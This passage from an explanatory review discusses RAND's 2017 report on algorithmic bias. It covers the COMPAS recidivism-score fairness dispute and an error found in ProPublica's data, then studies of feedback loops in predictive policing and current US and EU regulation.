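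The unequal errors can cause harm despite the proof. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a higher-risk label brings a longer penalty. Among defendants who would not be rearrested, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the label added twelve months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve on average about 2.6 months longer than such white defendants, at the Broward error rates for any offence. This would be disparate impact even if COMPAS met Northpointe's standard.

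The proof still allows the errors to be equalised. Chouldechova told ProPublica that she had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The same score would then have different consequences depending on a person's race. "You would have to treat people differently," she said. The law-review note *Reprogramming Fairness* argues for a race-conscious approach to sentencing algorithms because of this conflict, but many people would consider separate rules for each race unfair in themselves.

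Osoba and Welser don't cite Northpointe's reply or either proof, though all three were public before the report appeared in April 2017 and the reference list includes web pages they had checked as late as 8 March. They mention a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the proofs concern a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. Making the score more accurate would not remove that trade-off unless the score became perfect.

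The omission weakens Osoba and Welser's case for audits, because two auditors could examine the same Broward table and reach opposite verdicts if one compared predictive values and the other compared error rates. Somebody has to choose the measure before the audit begins, and COMPAS would have been Osoba and Welser's best example of why it matters who chooses.

### An error in the data

Northpointe and ProPublica argued over figures that were partly wrong. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of his job, noticed that ProPublica's two-year file included people whom Broward had scored after 1 April 2014, too late for ProPublica to have followed them for two years. ProPublica had correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so the file had 998 recidivists too many.

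Without the extra recidivists, the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2% overall, from 51% to 43% for Black defendants, and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, to 27.9% for Black defendants and 48.8% for white defendants, because the extra recidivists had much the same mix of scores as the others.

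The predictive values do change, to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. Nearly half of the people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years, rather than about two-fifths. The gap between the groups also grows from four points to six, so Northpointe's claim of predictive parity looks somewhat weaker. Northpointe used the same files for its reply and did not notice the fault. The violent-crime data have the same fault, so the base rates behind the ratio of 1.62 are probably too high, although Barenstein did not recalculate them.

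By then many computer scientists were using the Broward data to test new methods for making algorithms fair. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticised this practice, arguing that such datasets can contain many errors and measurement biases, and that good results on them mean little unless researchers account for how criminal justice works.

### Later research and present use

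Osoba returned to the subject in 2019 with a larger team that included Boudreaux. Their study, *Algorithmic equity*, examines criminal justice, car insurance and recruitment, and audits the use of algorithms in part of North Carolina's criminal justice system. It starts from several concepts of equity from philosophy, law and computer science, instead of treating bias as something an auditor can simply detect.

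Later RAND publications acknowledge the conflict openly. *Algorithms Teach Us Why Equity Is Hard* (2022) states that "all algorithms are unfair according to some definition of fairness". In *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (2023), Cabreros, Snoke, Osoba and colleagues advise the department to adopt specific definitions of equity. They still prefer algorithmic help to purely human decisions about personnel, because people can audit and constrain an algorithm.

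Broward County officials told ProPublica in December 2016 that they had not changed how they used COMPAS. The software has remained part of equivant's Northpointe Suite. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Karp (2023) discusses COMPAS first in an overview of American risk assessment instruments.

We can't determine from error rates alone whether such tools make courts less fair, because judges may ignore a score, and their decisions without one may be no more equal. The consultancy Policy Research Associates summarises a systematic review of studies that looked at legal decisions directly. Most of the evidence indicated that risk assessments did not lead to harsher treatment of racial and ethnic minorities, and more than a third of the articles found that the assessments had helped reduce existing disparities.

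A study of New York City by Arnold et al. is less reassuring about the recommendations themselves. They trained an algorithm without data on race or ethnicity and compared defendants with identical potential for pretrial misconduct. The algorithm recommended releasing white defendants at a rate eight percentage points higher than for Black defendants. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, produced a similar gap. Like ProPublica, they compared people who would behave the same way, so a score could meet Northpointe's standard and still fail theirs. Their result is compatible with the review's because an algorithm can recommend unequal treatment without being more unequal than the judges it advises.

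## The report's simulation of police patrols

Osoba and Welser simulated predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where officers should go. They mention a city that adopted such software because its "multi-variable equations" seemed more objective than human judgement. They use the simulation to argue that a reasonable-looking rule can lead to unfair policing even when groups commit crime at the same rate.

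The simulated population has two groups, which could differ by location, gender, type of crime or anything else. The police cannot find and respond to every crime. A "vigilance" parameter, which is higher for one group than the other, sets how closely the police watch each group and so how likely they are to discover a crime and act on it. After each round, the program raises vigilance where it has recorded more enforcement or where crime seems more likely. Osoba and Welser compare this to "broken windows" policing, which cracks down on minor disorder to prevent serious crime. Over 20 rounds, the gap between the two groups' enforcement rates widened although their crime rates stayed equal. This is a feedback loop, because the program's decisions produce the data that shape its next decisions.

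The report prints no equations or parameter values, so a reader can't rerun the simulation or see how much the result depends on its settings. Osoba and Welser nevertheless call it "more than just an illustrative tool" and say it also simulates unequal state surveillance. The simulation uses no data from any real city, so it can only show that such a loop is possible. The report cites the US Justice Department's 2016 investigation of the Baltimore police as evidence of actual unequal enforcement.

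Osoba and Welser consider policing fair if enforcement is proportional to crime across groups. The simulated police fail this test because the two groups commit equal amounts of crime but face unequal enforcement. The test is easy to apply in a simulation, where the programmer sets the true crime rate, but a real police force mostly has only its own records. If those records reflect where officers went, enforcement will look proportional to crime even when it isn't.

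Osoba and Welser add that an oil company could use a similar algorithm to choose drilling sites. Concentrating on places that had produced oil before might then be an advantage, because drilling sites do not need to be treated fairly.

### Why the gap widens

The following example is an illustration, not the report's model. Suppose the police give 55% of their attention to one group and 45% to the other, both groups commit the same amount of crime, and recorded crime is proportional to attention. The table compares two ways of dividing police attention in the next round.

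| Round | Larger share, if attention follows recorded crime | Larger share, if attention follows current attention × recorded crime |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 55% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 55% | 83.3% |

If police attention follows recorded crime, the original gap persists, and nobody can ever tell from the records that the groups are alike. This is already unfair by Osoba and Welser's test, but the gap stays the same size. It grows when the rule multiplies recorded crime by current attention, because recorded crime already depends on attention, which then counts twice. The widening therefore depends on the update rule as well as the data. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue more generally that algorithms in criminal justice fail because people build and deploy them badly, rather than because machine learning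 is bound to fail there.

The multiplying rule would also be bad for an oil company. Suppose the favoured field yields oil 10% of the time the company drills there, and the other field 11%. The favoured field's share still rises from 55% to 57.6% in the first round, and the company ends up drilling only the poorer field. The comparison with oil works only if the company explores enough to learn which field is better.

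### Oakland's drug records

Six months before the report appeared, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had tested a commercial algorithm on real police records. It came from PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software, which had published its method. PredPol divides a city into small squares and predicts each square's crime rate at time *t*:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

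Here μ is the square's baseline rate and the *t*ᵢ are the times of past recorded crimes. Each crime raises the prediction by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula contains nothing about race or individuals.

Lum and Isaac applied a predictive policing algorithm to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. If police had followed the algorithm's predictions for 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

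The algorithm produced that result by reproducing the pattern in the arrests, without a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its estimates then increasingly placed most crime in the squares it was already targeting.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which conducted the study, replied to critics that this second result doesn't require accurate estimates of drug use. That is right, but it does require the extra 20%, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. They also had none of the predictions that PredPol had given to police. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later studied such predictions, noted that independent reviews were rare because the companies had not published their raw data.

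### The mathematics of the loop

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out when such a loop runs away. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits.

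When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 55 and 45 balls, the long-run share averages 55%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Chance can widen or narrow the gap, but on average the gap does not change. Osoba and Welser's ever-widening gap between identical groups must therefore come from a stronger rule than this one.

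Unequal crime rates have a larger effect. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually receives all the visits, although dividing them in proportion to the crime rates would give it only 52%. But by a rough calculation, if each area starts with 100 balls, the officer would have to record trillions of crimes before the second area's share reached 90%.

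Patrols drift toward one area faster when crime rates differ more and the system discards old records, as PredPol does by using only data from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's data, removing each ball from the urn with a probability of 1% per day. They compared the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

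They then gave half the weight to crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where the officer goes. Their formula now gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols, which is still wrong, but only slightly. This improvement depends on residents being equally willing to report crime in both areas. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's own algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

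Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. This cancels the effect of the unequal patrols without changing the prediction software. In the simulations, the patrol shares then settled around the correct values. However, they assumed that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one neighbourhood than in another, the correction may fail.

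### Evidence from real patrols

The Los Angeles police used crime predictions in a randomised experiment between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined the experiment's arrest records for racial bias. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a financial interest in the result.

Each day, patrol officers in three divisions received a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were advised to spend their spare time there. Either the algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes. The researchers decided at random which map to hand out, and the officers didn't know which kind they had. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The algorithm was trained on crimes reported to the police, not on arrests.

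Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the racial and ethnic mix of people arrested, either across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were roughly double those inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per reported crime were no higher in two divisions, and in the third they fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per 100 crimes.

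The experiment is good evidence that switching from these analysts to this algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested. It can't establish that either was fair, because the analysts' choices could have been biased in the same way. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they counted only arrests, not stops or searches. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Analyst days and algorithm days alternated at random, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could enter the data used on the other, and any distortion that built up over months would have affected both.

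They warned that the result might not hold for software trained on arrests or on offences where officers have more discretion. Lum and Isaac simulated those conditions, so the two studies are compatible.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring what happens inside the boxes. In November 2019, a large, unnamed American police force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. Officers received a new set of boxes, but PredPol went on calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they never saw.

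The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. They also increased the racial disparity in arrests for serious violence, mainly because arrests of white people fell. The disparity in arrests at traffic incidents also increased, and there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose at these incidents.

According to these findings, the direction of a feedback loop depends on the crime. A patrol that deters robbery lowers the next prediction for that square, so the loop corrects itself, but if officers find more traffic offences and the software learns from them, the prediction goes up. Osoba and Welser's simulation includes discovery but not deterrence, so its loop can only push predictions up.

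Predictive policing may not reduce crime. RAND's own trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, a July 2026 review. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrol when police used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the two reductions differed.

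### Present use and the law

Police forces still buy software that predicts where crime will happen. Spitler (2026) reports in *Fighting Pre-Crime?* that Palantir's data platform Gotham is sold to them as able to pinpoint likely crime locations. The term "predictive policing" has become less popular than the practice itself. Jim Bueermann said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that vendors' tools were "being renamed and repositioned" and that some could soon be standard equipment.

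Some newer American programmes select drivers instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the US Border Patrol scans licence plate reader records and flags vehicles whose journeys look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. Feedback could arise here too, because searches produce evidence only about the drivers officers stop.

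American rules vary by place. Oakland has banned predictive policing. Its chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, told Wood (*Predictive policing*) that a complete ban would save the city from repeating the debate for every new purchase. Colorado is the strictest of the four states that the research organisation CNA (2026) compared. It requires annual impact assessments and explicitly limits predictive policing. Texas relies more on public disclosure, notice to the people affected, and human review. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order seeking to override certain state AI laws, but the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that it doesn't affect state laws on police use of AI. In Britain, the civil liberties group Liberty is still campaigning for binding rules and compulsory independent testing.

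Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act treats such systems as high-risk and requires safeguards such as human oversight, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

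Predictions about places are also outside the ban. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, give the example of software that scores city districts on past crime to help decide where to send patrols. The ban can apply only if the system also uses a district's score to profile a person, such as a resident. Article 5(1)(d) would therefore not prohibit a version of Osoba and Welser's algorithm that divided people by neighbourhood, even if it behaved exactly as in their simulation.

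The safeguards for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes those used in law enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
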